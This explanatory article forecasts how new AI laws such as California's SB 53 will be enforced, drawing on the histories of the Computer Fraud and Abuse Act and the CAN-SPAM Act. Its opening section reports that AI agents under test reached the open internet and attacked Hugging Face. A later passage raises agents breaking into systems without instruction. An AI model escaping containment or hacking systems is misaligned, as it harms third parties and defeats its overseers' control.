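# Forecasting how untested AI laws will be enforced and interpreted

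## What can be forecast about a law that has never been used

An untested statute is one that no court has interpreted and under which no one has been charged, sued or fined. Every statute starts out untested, but in older fields this hardly matters, because lawyers can read a new statute alongside decades of cases on its predecessors. Laws that address artificial intelligence by name have few predecessors, since legislators wrote nearly all of them within the last few years. The companies that must obey these laws, and the legislators elsewhere who are considering copying them, have little evidence beyond the text of how the laws will be applied. Forecasting such a law means using the history of similar laws to estimate when officials will first use it, whether it will survive a court challenge, and how much conduct it will eventually cover.

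One example is California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) gave its effective date as 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Its main requirement is that large developers publish and follow a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework. A lawyer at one of those companies would like to know when the state will first sue under SB 53 and how judges will interpret its wording.

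In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that state officials thought the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack anyway, announcing the case on 16 November in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). But the cover page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists only older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. This is called enforcement under general law, in which officials use an old, broad statute against the kind of conduct that a newer statute addresses. By early December SB 53 had been in force for eleven months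 and nobody had brought a case under it.

### From signing to amendment

A law's duties often begin after it is signed, on its effective date. For SB 53 that date came three months after signing, and for some other laws it comes years after. Waiting times for enforcement are measured from the effective date because nobody can violate the law before then.

Some statutes allow a cure period, during which an alleged violator can fix the problem before anyone may seek a penalty. An official may send notice and the company may fix the fault without the public ever hearing of it, so such a law can change behaviour for years without producing a case. SB 53's penalty section has no cure period.

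Investigations are mostly invisible too, but this one was public. California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). How long an investigation lasts depends partly on how far the target cooperates. In the complaint, which followed about seven weeks after the subpoena, the state's lawyers accuse OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

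The first case brought under a law may not lead to a judgment. Many defendants settle, which ends the case without a judge interpreting the statute, so officials can enforce a law repeatedly without its meaning becoming any clearer. Even when a trial court does interpret the statute, its reading generally binds only the parties. Other courts must follow an interpretation only if it comes from an appeal.

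Legislators can amend a law at any point, and SB 53 came under pressure to change before any case was brought under it. In August 2026, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks more tightly (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

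Litigation can also come early, through a pre-enforcement challenge, which asks a court to block a law before anyone has paid a penalty under it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought one against a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. It filed on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and the law took effect three days later.

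### Three quantities and their definitions

Of the three quantities, the wait for first enforcement is the easiest to state and the easiest to get wrong. First enforcement here means the first criminal charge, civil complaint or fine under the statute itself. Warning letters and investigations do not count, because officials publicise some and keep others quiet, which makes dates for different laws impossible to compare. First convictions do not count either, because they may come years after the first charge, and some charges never end in conviction. For SB 53, the date depends on the definition. Someone who counted investigations might date its first use to August 2026, while someone who counted any suit over dangerous AI testing would say November. Under the strict definition used here, SB 53 has not yet been enforced.

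The wait also depends on who may sue. Some laws contain a private right of action, which lets injured people bring cases themselves, while others leave enforcement to a public official with a limited budget. SB 53 is in the second group. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. Four advocacy groups that wanted to sue over similar incidents therefore used the unfair competition law, the same general statute that Bonta used. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) presents their case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Bonta is asking for only $2,500 per violation under that law, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), although the total can grow quickly if a court counts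 violations generously.

AB 2013 fits the definition poorly because it has no enforcement clause. LawAI, a legal research institute, expected the Attorney General to act on it through the unfair competition law. Such a statute can never have a first enforcement in the strict sense, so including it in a table of waiting times would make enforcement look slower than it is.

The second quantity is whether anyone challenges the law as unconstitutional, and with what result. A preliminary injunction stops enforcement only while a case proceeds. It reflects a judge's early estimate of who will win, and a higher court may reverse it. The effect of a win also depends on the type of challenge. A facial challenge targets the law as a whole, and a win removes the law, or the part at issue, for everybody. xAI brought a facial challenge, arguing that the provisions of AB 2013 "are unconstitutional on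 their face". An as-applied challenge targets the law's use in one situation, and a win may leave the law standing for everyone except the person who sued.

Reach, the third quantity, is the range of people and conduct that a law covers. It can grow when judges read the law's words broadly or legislators add to them. Courts and legislatures can also narrow it, as can a prosecutor's office that adopts a policy of leaving certain conduct alone. Reach has no natural unit, so the workable way to measure it is to check whether the law covered particular kinds of conduct on its effective date and whether it covers them now. The number of cases is a poor substitute, because it can rise while the law's reach narrows.

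### Law in books and law in action

Even a careful reading of a statute may not show how it will be applied. The American legal scholar Roscoe Pound gave the classic explanation in a 1910 article, *Law in Books and Law in Action*. He opened with a scene from Mark Twain in which Tom Sawyer insists that he and Huck Finn dig a prisoner out with case-knives, because adventure books do it that way. When the knives prove useless, the boys switch to picks but keep calling them case-knives. Pound thought that courts and officials often did the same, stating the official rule while following another in practice. His distinction between the rules on the page and the rules that govern people became a founding idea for the empirical study of law.

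Much of how a new statute works in practice depends on early administrative decisions that get little public attention. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists several that California still has to make: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. According to the paper, these choices will likely shape how the state handles AI risk for years. The text of SB 53 doesn't settle them, but past laws show how officials and judges tended to fill similar gaps.

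### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how soon, something happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of cases the forecaster has chosen as comparable. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained why people neglect both. They separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. They estimate how long a project will take by thinking through its steps, and so underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely obstacles will arise. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such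 projects usually take, which they called the external approach and later writers call the outside view.

Kahneman and Tversky's distinction between singular information, about the law itself, and distributional information, about similar laws, applies fairly easily to statutes. For SB 53, the singular information includes its wording, Bonta's evident eagerness to sue AI companies and the Hugging Face attack, all of which might suggest a quick first case. The distributional information is how long the first case took under other technology laws. Kahneman and Tversky's rule is that the prediction should fall between the average for similar laws and the forecaster's impression of this one, and closer to the average the less predictable such outcomes have been. If impressions have had no predictive value, the average is the best guess for every law.

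The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned this into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. Cost forecasts had missed by an average of 44.7% for railways and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over seventy years. Because the errors ran mostly in one direction, Flyvbjerg blamed bias rather than poor data. None of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed used a reference class.

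It is hard to find a reference class that is both similar enough and large enough. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, covered in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), are the closest matches for one another, but they are too new to have a record. The class of all American technology statutes is far larger, but it mixes criminal laws that any federal prosecutor can use with civil laws that only one state office can enforce. Flyvbjerg acknowledged that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. Both problems may apply to frontier AI. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, but they also noted that people ignore the record partly because they feel their problem is unique. Even so, with only a handful of comparable laws, a forecast should give a wide range rather than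 a date.

A reference class of comparable laws has to include those that have not yet had a first case. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. The team guessed it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. If the expert had considered only finished curricula, the forecast would have left out the chance of giving up.

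Statutes raise the same problem in two forms. A law struck down or repealed before anyone uses it resembles a team that gave up. A law that remains in force but unused is a censored observation, meaning that its first case has not happened yet and only a minimum waiting time is known. Suppose that three laws had their first cases after one, two and three years, and that two others have had none after eight and ten. The median wait is two years if the unused laws are left out and three if they are included. Including them also shows that a law can go at least eight years without a case. In such a table, SB 53 would be recorded as "more than eleven months".

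### The grounds of constitutional attack

A forecast of court challenges also needs to be broken down by legal ground, because a law that is safe on one ground may be weak on another. Five grounds recur in American litigation over technology laws.

Free speech is the most common worry for laws about information. The First Amendment limits the government's power both to punish speech and to compel it. When a law singles out speech for its content, judges usually require a compelling reason and a rule no broader than that reason requires. They are more lenient about plain factual disclosures in commerce. xAI argued that AB 2013 compels it to speak and also discriminates by viewpoint, since it exempts some kinds of model and not others, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The frontier AI laws are open to the compelled speech argument because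 they work largely by requiring companies to publish and report information.

A law can be challenged as too vague under the guarantee of due process, which requires that an ordinary person be able to tell what the law forbids and that its wording not leave officials free to pick their targets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported that xAI also challenged AB 2013 on this ground. LawAI identified a likely weakness in the law, which calls for a "high-level summary" of training data without specifying how detailed it must be. Judges can often save a vague law by interpreting it narrowly, so a vagueness challenge that fails may still narrow the law. xAI made a less common argument too, that forced disclosure of trade secrets takes private property without compensation.

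The interstate commerce argument rests on the clause of the Constitution that gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts infer from it that a state may not favour its own businesses or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. Laws on online services are especially open to this argument because a company that changes a website or a model to satisfy one state will often change it for all of them.

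Equal protection requires a state to treat like cases alike. In ordinary business regulation, the state needs only a rational reason for treating companies differently, so a large developer that objected to rules from which smaller rivals are exempt would probably lose. Courts review distinctions by race or sex much more strictly, so equal protection challenges are more relevant to laws against discrimination by software than to laws on catastrophic risk.

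Under federal preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can declare an override explicitly, or courts can infer one because obeying both laws is impossible or because federal rules already cover the whole subject. Past judgments are a weaker guide to preemption than to other questions, since the outcome may depend on a future vote in Congress. A state statute can be valid when it takes effect and lose its force years later because Congress has acted.

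## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act: a law that grew for decades before it was cut back

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. Congress passed the first version in 1984, and the Act's reach mostly grew for 25 years and has mostly shrunk since. Forecasters therefore have more than forty years of charges, rulings and amendments to study. The Act's central offence is accessing a computer "without authorization". Congress has never defined that phrase, according to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, a page by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

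### One defendant in two years

Before 1984, prosecutors had to use older laws against people who broke into computers. Ian Murphy got into an AT&T system and changed its clocks so that customers paid off-peak rates at peak hours. He was convicted in 1982 of receiving stolen goods, according to the trade site Smarter MSP. In 1983, a group of teenagers known as the 414 Gang broke into the computers of a New York cancer hospital and could have altered the radiation records of 6,000 patients. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the later rewrite of the law, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), cites that case as a reason for a federal law.

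The 1984 statute, which became law on 12 October, was short. It made it a felony to access classified information in a computer without authorization, and a misdemeanour to access financial records held by banks or to trespass in a government computer.

Jonathan Mayer's *Cybercrime Litigation*, a 2016 study of cases under the Act, identifies the first defendant as Phillip Fadriquela, a 26-year-old data processing worker in Los Angeles who broke into federal systems at night. The press reported his indictment on 11 February 1985, less than four months after the Act became law. Mayer cites a 1987 article by two lawyers who found that nobody else had ever been indicted under the 1984 version.

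The drafting was probably part of the reason. Justice Department lawyers worried that, to convict someone of trespassing in a government computer, they might have to prove that the intruder had used or changed the information there. They also worried that they might have to show harm to the government's operations as a whole, which the Senate committee agreed would be extremely difficult. In 1985 the department was already testifying before a House subcommittee on bills to amend the new provision.

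Congress rewrote the law on 16 October 1986, in *Public Law 99-474* (1986). It removed both doubts and added three offences: fraud by computer, damage to data, and trafficking in passwords. The new fraud and damage offences applied to "Federal interest computers", meaning computers used by the government or banks, or groups of computers in more than one state. The committee had rejected proposals for the broadest possible statute, preferring to leave most computer crime to the states.

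The first charge under the rewritten Act took longer. Herbert Zinn, a Chicago teenager, broke into Defense Department computers, and Smarter MSP dates the charges against him to 1988, 14 to 27 months after the rewrite. The encyclopedia entry *Computer Fraud and Abuse Legislation* describes his January 1989 conviction as the first under the Act. Popular accounts often give that distinction to Robert Tappan Morris, although a grand jury did not indict him until July 1989, 33 months after the rewrite. Mayer gives it to Fadriquela, because the 1986 law only amended and renamed the law Fadriquela had broken. The wait for first enforcement was therefore four months, 14 to 27 months, or 33 months, depending on the starting date and defendant.

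In November 1988 Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed thousands of machines. He argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The court disagreed in March 1991, in what another encyclopedia entry, *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, calls the first federal appeal ruling on the statute. The judges held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so a person who broke in on purpose was responsible for damage he never meant to cause. The Senate committee, however, had described the offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data. The first authoritative interpretation of the Act was therefore broader than its drafters' summary, and it came almost six and a half years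 after the 1984 law.

### How the Act grew

Congress did much of the widening itself, through amendments that never defined authorization. In 1994 it added a private right of action for people and companies that had suffered losses. In 1996 it replaced "Federal interest computer" with "protected computer", a term that included any computer used in interstate commerce and so came to cover nearly every machine on the internet. The same amendments extended the ban on taking financial records to information of almost any kind. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress extended the Act to some computers abroad, and in 2008 it dropped a requirement that the theft of information involve communication across state lines.

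The longest dispute came from a phrase that the committee introduced in 1986. The 1984 text covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". The committee found this cumbersome and replaced it with "exceeds authorized access", which the Act defines as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The definition does not mention purpose, so an employee who opened a file for a bad reason was still committing a crime only if the change was stylistic. The committee described the change as a simplification, but two of its members, Senators Charles Mathias and Patrick Leahy, wrote in the same report that it removed one of the law's murkier grounds of liability.

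Most early appeal rulings on insiders favoured the wider reading. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), an employee who had decided to quit and start his own business erased the files on his company laptop. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that his disloyalty had ended his authorization to use the machine. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), the appeals court in Atlanta upheld the conviction of a Social Security Administration worker who had broken agency policy by looking up personal records for private reasons. In 1997, however, the Boston court had overturned the computer fraud conviction of a tax agency employee who browsed taxpayers' files, because he had gained nothing of value from it. But the 1996 amendments had already made it an offence just to obtain such information, so the ruling did little to help later defendants.

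Mayer compiled hundreds of civil and criminal pleadings and found that cases under the Act had multiplied nationwide, but most did not resemble hacking. The great majority of civil claims came from ordinary business and employment disputes. In one, a chain of surgical clinics sued a manager, Dyanne Deuel, for opening a patient's electronic chart, after she had accused its doctors of covering up malpractice. The most common type of criminal case involved a low-level government employee who had misused data.

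The 1986 committee had tried to prevent those prosecutions. It left "exceeds authorized access" out of the offence of trespassing in government computers because it thought employers should discipline staff who looked at the wrong files in their own department. But the protection covered only that offence, and prosecutors could bring similar cases under the offence of obtaining information, which Congress had since expanded.

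### How courts and prosecutors cut it back

The first important limit on the Act came from a trial court, on constitutional grounds. Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, helped run a fake MySpace profile of a teenage boy that befriended and then turned on a 13-year-old neighbour, who killed herself. Federal prosecutors argued that Drew had accessed MySpace without authorization because she had broken its terms of use, and a jury convicted her of misdemeanours. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), the judge agreed that the Act's wording covered her conduct but set the verdict aside, because a law that made every breach of a website's terms a crime would be unconstitutionally vague. As a trial court ruling, it bound no other court.

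The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached a similar result in *United States v. Nosal* (2012) by interpreting the statute. David Nosal had left a recruitment firm and persuaded former colleagues to download information from its confidential database for a competing business. His colleagues had permission to use the database, but company policy forbade them to share what was in it. The court held that the Act applies to breaking limits on access, not limits on use. Otherwise, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote, people could go to prison for falsely describing themselves as "tall, dark and handsome" online, against a site's rules. A few months later the appeals court in Richmond adopted the same reading in *WEC Carolina Energy Solutions v. Miller*, a civil suit against an employee accused of taking documents to a competitor, and the appeals court in New York followed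 in 2015. The same misuse of an employer's database could now be a crime under the Act in Atlanta but not in San Francisco.

The Justice Department asked Congress to restore the broad reading of the Act that courts had rejected. In 2011 the department and the White House drafted amendments that would have widened the Act and lengthened sentences, and versions of these proposals came back in 2013 and 2015. One department official told a Senate subcommittee in 2015 that the narrow rulings were "unfortunate". Officials also promised that they had no interest in prosecuting harmless violations of workplace rules. Congress passed none of the proposals, but it did not write the narrow reading into the statute either.

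The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence plate database in return for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He was entitled to use the database, though only for police work. The appeals court in Atlanta had upheld his conviction, relying on *Rodriguez*. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

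Much of the argument was about the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took it to mean by using a computer that the person has permission to use. On that reading, people exceed authorized access only if they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. Barrett compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, for a whole system and for each area inside it. The government cited the 1984 wording about purposes in its favour, but Barrett thought its removal counted against the government. She also warned that the government's reading would criminalise a huge amount of ordinary computer use.

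Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, argued that entitlement normally depends on circumstances. A valet is entitled to drive a customer's car to park it, but not to take it for a joyride. In his view, an officer who may search a database only for police work is likewise not entitled to search it in exchange for a bribe. He thought this was the ordinary meaning of the words, and that a law's wide reach was no reason to read it differently. The dissent shows that the text could still support the broad reading after more than thirty years of litigation. The majority also left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and written policies do too.

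That question mattered for scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. In 2017 LinkedIn demanded that hiQ Labs, a small analytics company, stop collecting public profiles. hiQ sued first and won an injunction, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2019. The Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. The judges reasoned that a website open to everyone has no gate to raise or lower, so visiting it is probably not access "without authorization". But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

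In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy instructing federal prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms or an employer's computer rules, and not to charge security researchers who act in good faith. The policy gave up most of what the department had asked Congress to protect. It does not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw it.

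| Step | Date | Effect on reach | Years since 1984 Act | Years since 1986 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Morris* appeal | March 1991 | Wider | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| *Citrin* | March 2006 | Wider | 21.4 | 19.4 |
| *Drew* | August 2009 | Narrower | 24.9 | 22.9 |
| *Rodriguez* | December 2010 | Wider | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| *Nosal* | April 2012 | Narrower | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| *Van Buren* | June 2021 | Narrower | 36.6 | 34.6 |
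| *hiQ*, second appeal | April 2022 | Narrower | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Charging policy | May 2022 | Narrower | 37.6 | 35.6 |

### Scrapers and AI agents

Website owners still sue under the Act, especially over pages behind a login. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that the travel site Booking.com had violated it through the scraping of Ryanair's website. In January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 loss that such civil claims require.

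The first appeal ruling on AI agents concerned an online shopping assistant. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for hiding when the assistant was shopping and for refusing to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the precedent Amazon relied on, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit held that a company lacked authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook users had given it their passwords. The trial judge applied that rule to Perplexity on 9 March 2026 and ordered it to stay off Amazon's site. Eight days later the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for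 Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as an improvement on the trial court's reasoning. The appeal judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, because its customers had done so, using the assistant as their tool. They did not ask whether Perplexity had authorization. The Act punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the judges concluded that software is not a person. They also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for sending an agent to shop for them.

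The judges limited the decision to the facts before them. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that the decision depended on where the software ran. Comet's assistant works through the browser on the user's own computer, so Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Many newer agents run on their developers' machines, and the judges left open whether a developer's control over such an agent could count as access. Wu would ask whom the agent is acting for. The developer would share its customer's permission to use the site unless it used the session for its own purposes. Wu concedes that a website cannot see the customer's instructions, so it might have to sue to find out whether the developer had followed them. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that courts would examine what each developer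 does to help its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

The judges also did not have to consider an agent that breaks in without anyone's instruction. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) raised that question the day after the ruling, only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Act requires intentional access, so if software cannot be the offender, prosecutors would have to find a person who intended the break-in. The 1986 Senate report may help them, because the committee wrote that someone who enters a system by mistake but deliberately stays should face prosecution. A developer that learned its agent was inside another company's system and let it continue might fit that description, although no court has decided the point.

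On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon changed its approach and filed a revised complaint that relied more on contract law than on hacking law, Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). LinkedIn had also relied on contract law to beat hiQ. Mayer had already concluded that the Act was largely redundant in civil cases because plaintiffs usually had other claims.

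### Why the central term stayed open

The meaning of "exceeds authorized access" remained unsettled for almost 35 years after Congress introduced the phrase. Few appeals courts had ruled on insiders before *Citrin*, which came almost twenty years after the phrase was introduced, and the Supreme Court let the lower courts disagree for nine years after *Nosal*. Congress could have settled the meaning whenever it amended the Act. Other new laws may take as long to settle if their key words are as vague and cases are as slow to reach the higher courts.

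Early litigation widened the Act, but this pattern may be harder to generalise because it depended partly on who brought the cases. Prosecutors chose the first defendants, some of whom had plainly broken into computers. After 1994 employers could also sue, and they had reason to argue for a broad definition of unauthorized access against departing employees. The same wording applies in civil and criminal cases, so a definition won against a former employee could later help to convict a criminal defendant. SB 53 has no private right of action, so any early expansion would have to come from cases that the Attorney General chose to bring. But SB 53 imposes civil rather than criminal penalties, so a developer could not count on the rule of lenity, which helped both Nosal and Perplexity.

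## Anti-spam laws: quick first cases, little effect on spam

In 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, the main federal law on unwanted commercial email. Its rules were much more detailed than the hacking law's, and officials were using it within four months of it taking effect on 1 January 2004.

The Act allows companies to email people who never asked to hear from them, as long as they don't use false sender information or misleading subject lines. An unsolicited message must carry a postal address, a notice that it is an advertisement and a working way to refuse further mail. A sender who receives a refusal has ten business days to stop. The Act also created five crimes, aimed at tricks for getting past spam filters, such as hacking into other people's computers to send bulk mail or opening email accounts under false names.

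The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces the civil rules along with the Justice Department, several other federal agencies and state attorneys general. Internet service providers can also sue, but people who receive spam cannot.

Congress also wanted a single national standard for email marketing, so the Act overrides state laws written specifically for commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit falsity or deception. General state laws on fraud, trespass and contract survived. The officials and companies the FTC interviewed for *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), a report that Congress had ordered, were divided over the override. A lawyer from the California Attorney General's office complained of losing useful state penalties, while a trade group for email senders counted the override among the Act's main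 achievements. The same disagreement has returned in federal attempts to displace state AI laws.

### Four months to the first charges

Microsoft was one of the first to use the Act, suing several alleged spammers on 9 March 2004, 68 days after it took effect. The FTC filed its first case on 23 April, against Phoenix Avatar, a business that sold diet patches through spam. Five days later, federal agents arrested two Detroit-area men, Christopher Chung and Mark Sadek, and had warrants for two more. The Department of Justice (2004) accused the group of sending hundreds of thousands of messages with false headers, the part of an email that shows where it came from. According to the FTC, prosecutors charged them with mail fraud as well as violations of the Act.

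The first conviction came from a different case. Nicholas Tombros had driven around the Venice area of Los Angeles looking for unsecured wireless networks, which he used to send advertisements for pornographic websites. He pleaded guilty in September 2004 but was not sentenced for nearly three years, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spammers sentenced* (2007). The main Detroit defendant, Daniel Lin, pleaded guilty in January 2006, almost 21 months after the charges, the Associated Press (2006) reported. Two of his three counts concerned spam and the third was for illegally possessing guns. The other three men were still under investigation at the time, according to Chief Marketer's *Spammer Cops Plea, Faces at Least Two Years*. The FTC settled the Phoenix Avatar case for $15,000. The judgment was for $230,000, the total sales of the diet patches, but the FTC agreed to suspend it.

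Enforcement started quickly partly because the FTC had already brought 62 spam cases under older law, mainly using its general power to stop deceptive business practices. It had experienced staff and knew how spammers worked. The Justice Department spent the first months briefing prosecutors on the Act and opening investigations. When forecasting the first case under a new law, it therefore helps to check whether officials were already bringing similar cases without it.

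### What the early cases left unused

Prosecutors also brought the first charge under the 1984 hacking law in about four months, but they never brought a second, whereas enforcers brought more than 50 cases under CAN-SPAM in its first two years. The time to the first case could not have predicted this difference between the two laws.

A few enforcers brought the 50 cases. By December 2005, the FTC had brought 20 of them, and state attorneys general had filed only three in federal court, one jointly with the FTC. The FTC knew of no civil case brought by any federal agency other than itself and the Justice Department. Internet providers had sued more than 100 named defendants and over 580 they could not yet identify. AOL won $13 million in one of these suits.

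Enforcers had also left parts of the Act unused. Prosecutors had charged nobody under the ban on opening large numbers of email accounts with false details, or under the ban on falsely claiming blocks of internet addresses. The FTC had never used a provision against sellers who let spammers promote their goods in emails with false headers, partly because it would have to prove that the seller knew, or should have known, about the headers. Each duty in a statute has its own time to first enforcement, and the first case under the statute may enforce only one of them.

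Counting cases can also exaggerate what a new law adds. Nine of the FTC's 20 cases also alleged violations of the older FTC Act, and the criminal cases often included older offences too. In June 2009 the well-known spammer Alan Ralsky and four others pleaded guilty in Detroit over a stock fraud scheme that used bulk email. Corbin (2009), in *DoJ scores largest ever CAN-SPAM prosecution*, described it as the Justice Department's largest case under CAN-SPAM. Ralsky received a 51-month sentence that November, but according to the Department of Justice the charges also included wire fraud, mail fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors could probably have brought most of that case without CAN-SPAM.

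### Retailers complied and spammers did not

Several organisations measured compliance in the Act's first two years, and the FTC's 2005 report collected their results.

| Who measured | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EmailLabs, January 2004 | Messages from top online retailers | 87% had an unsubscribe link; 56% had a postal address |
| JupiterResearch, April 2004 | Leading email marketers | 64% gave a postal address |
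| Arial Software, 2004 | More than 1,000 top online retailers | 1.8% ignored requests to stop |
| FTC staff, July 2005 | 100 top online retailers | All offered a way to refuse mail; 89% honoured refusals |
| MX Logic, from January 2004 | 10,000 randomly chosen emails a week | On average 3% met all the requirements checked |

The first four studies sampled well-known companies, while MX Logic sampled messages. Because spammers send far more mail than retailers do, nearly every large retailer could obey the law while almost all of the email that MX Logic checked broke it. The monthly compliance rate in MX Logic's samples ranged from 0.54% in January 2004 to 7% that December.

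The retailers' good results don't show that the Act changed their behaviour. The FTC acknowledged that legitimate companies had not been faking headers before 2004 and that the opt-out rules copied practices that reputable retailers already followed. Chief Marketer reported an FTC official's comparison, in which 66% of opt-out links in commercial email had not worked before the Act and 89% of online retailers honoured opt-out requests afterwards. But the first figure was for commercial email in general and the second was for leading retailers, so the difference may be mostly due to who was sampled.

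Evidence on the amount of spam was mixed. MX Logic found that spam made up 67% of the email passing through its systems in the first eight months of 2005, a 9% drop from the same period in 2004. MessageLabs, another filtering company, put the share at 63% when the Act was passed and 65% in July 2005, after a peak the summer before. AOL reported that its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003, but it was counting spam that reached its members, and filters were improving quickly. In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of email users who found spam annoying fell from 77% in February 2004 to 67% in January 2005. Edward Naughton, a lawyer quoted in United Press International's column *The Web* (2005), called the Act largely ineffective and said that most data showed spam had increased.

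The FTC's report rejected spam volume as a measure of the Act's success because changes in filtering and in spammers' methods affected volume much more than the Act did. Yet the FTC said in its press release on the report that rigorous enforcement had deterred spammers and that consumers were receiving less spam as a result. The report's reasoning doesn't support that claim. Matthew Bishop, a computer scientist the FTC hired to assess the Act, concluded in *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act* that the law made unwanted mail easier to block if senders complied.

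Most spammers had little reason to comply. Between 60% and 80% of spam came from computers that spammers had hijacked without the owners' knowledge. In another report to Congress, the FTC explained that investigators had to find the spammer, prove that he was responsible and then collect the money. A retailer with a brand and a known address was much easier to punish, though it was also less likely to break the law. Frontier AI developers resemble the retailers in that officials know who they are and where to find them.

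### Virginia's law and anonymous speech

Virginia's criminal spam law banned falsifying an email's routing information when sending unsolicited bulk mail, and made it a felony to send more than 10,000 such messages in a day. Because the law targeted falsity, the federal Act left it in place. One trade group representative told the FTC that Virginia's law was a good example of a state law that supplemented the federal one.

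In July 2003 Jeremy Jaynes sent more than 55,000 advertising emails with faked sender information from his home in North Carolina to AOL subscribers. AOL's servers were in Virginia, so that state prosecuted him. In November 2004 he became the first person convicted under Virginia's anti-spam law, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *Commonwealth v. Jaynes (amicus)* (2005). He was sentenced to nine years in prison.

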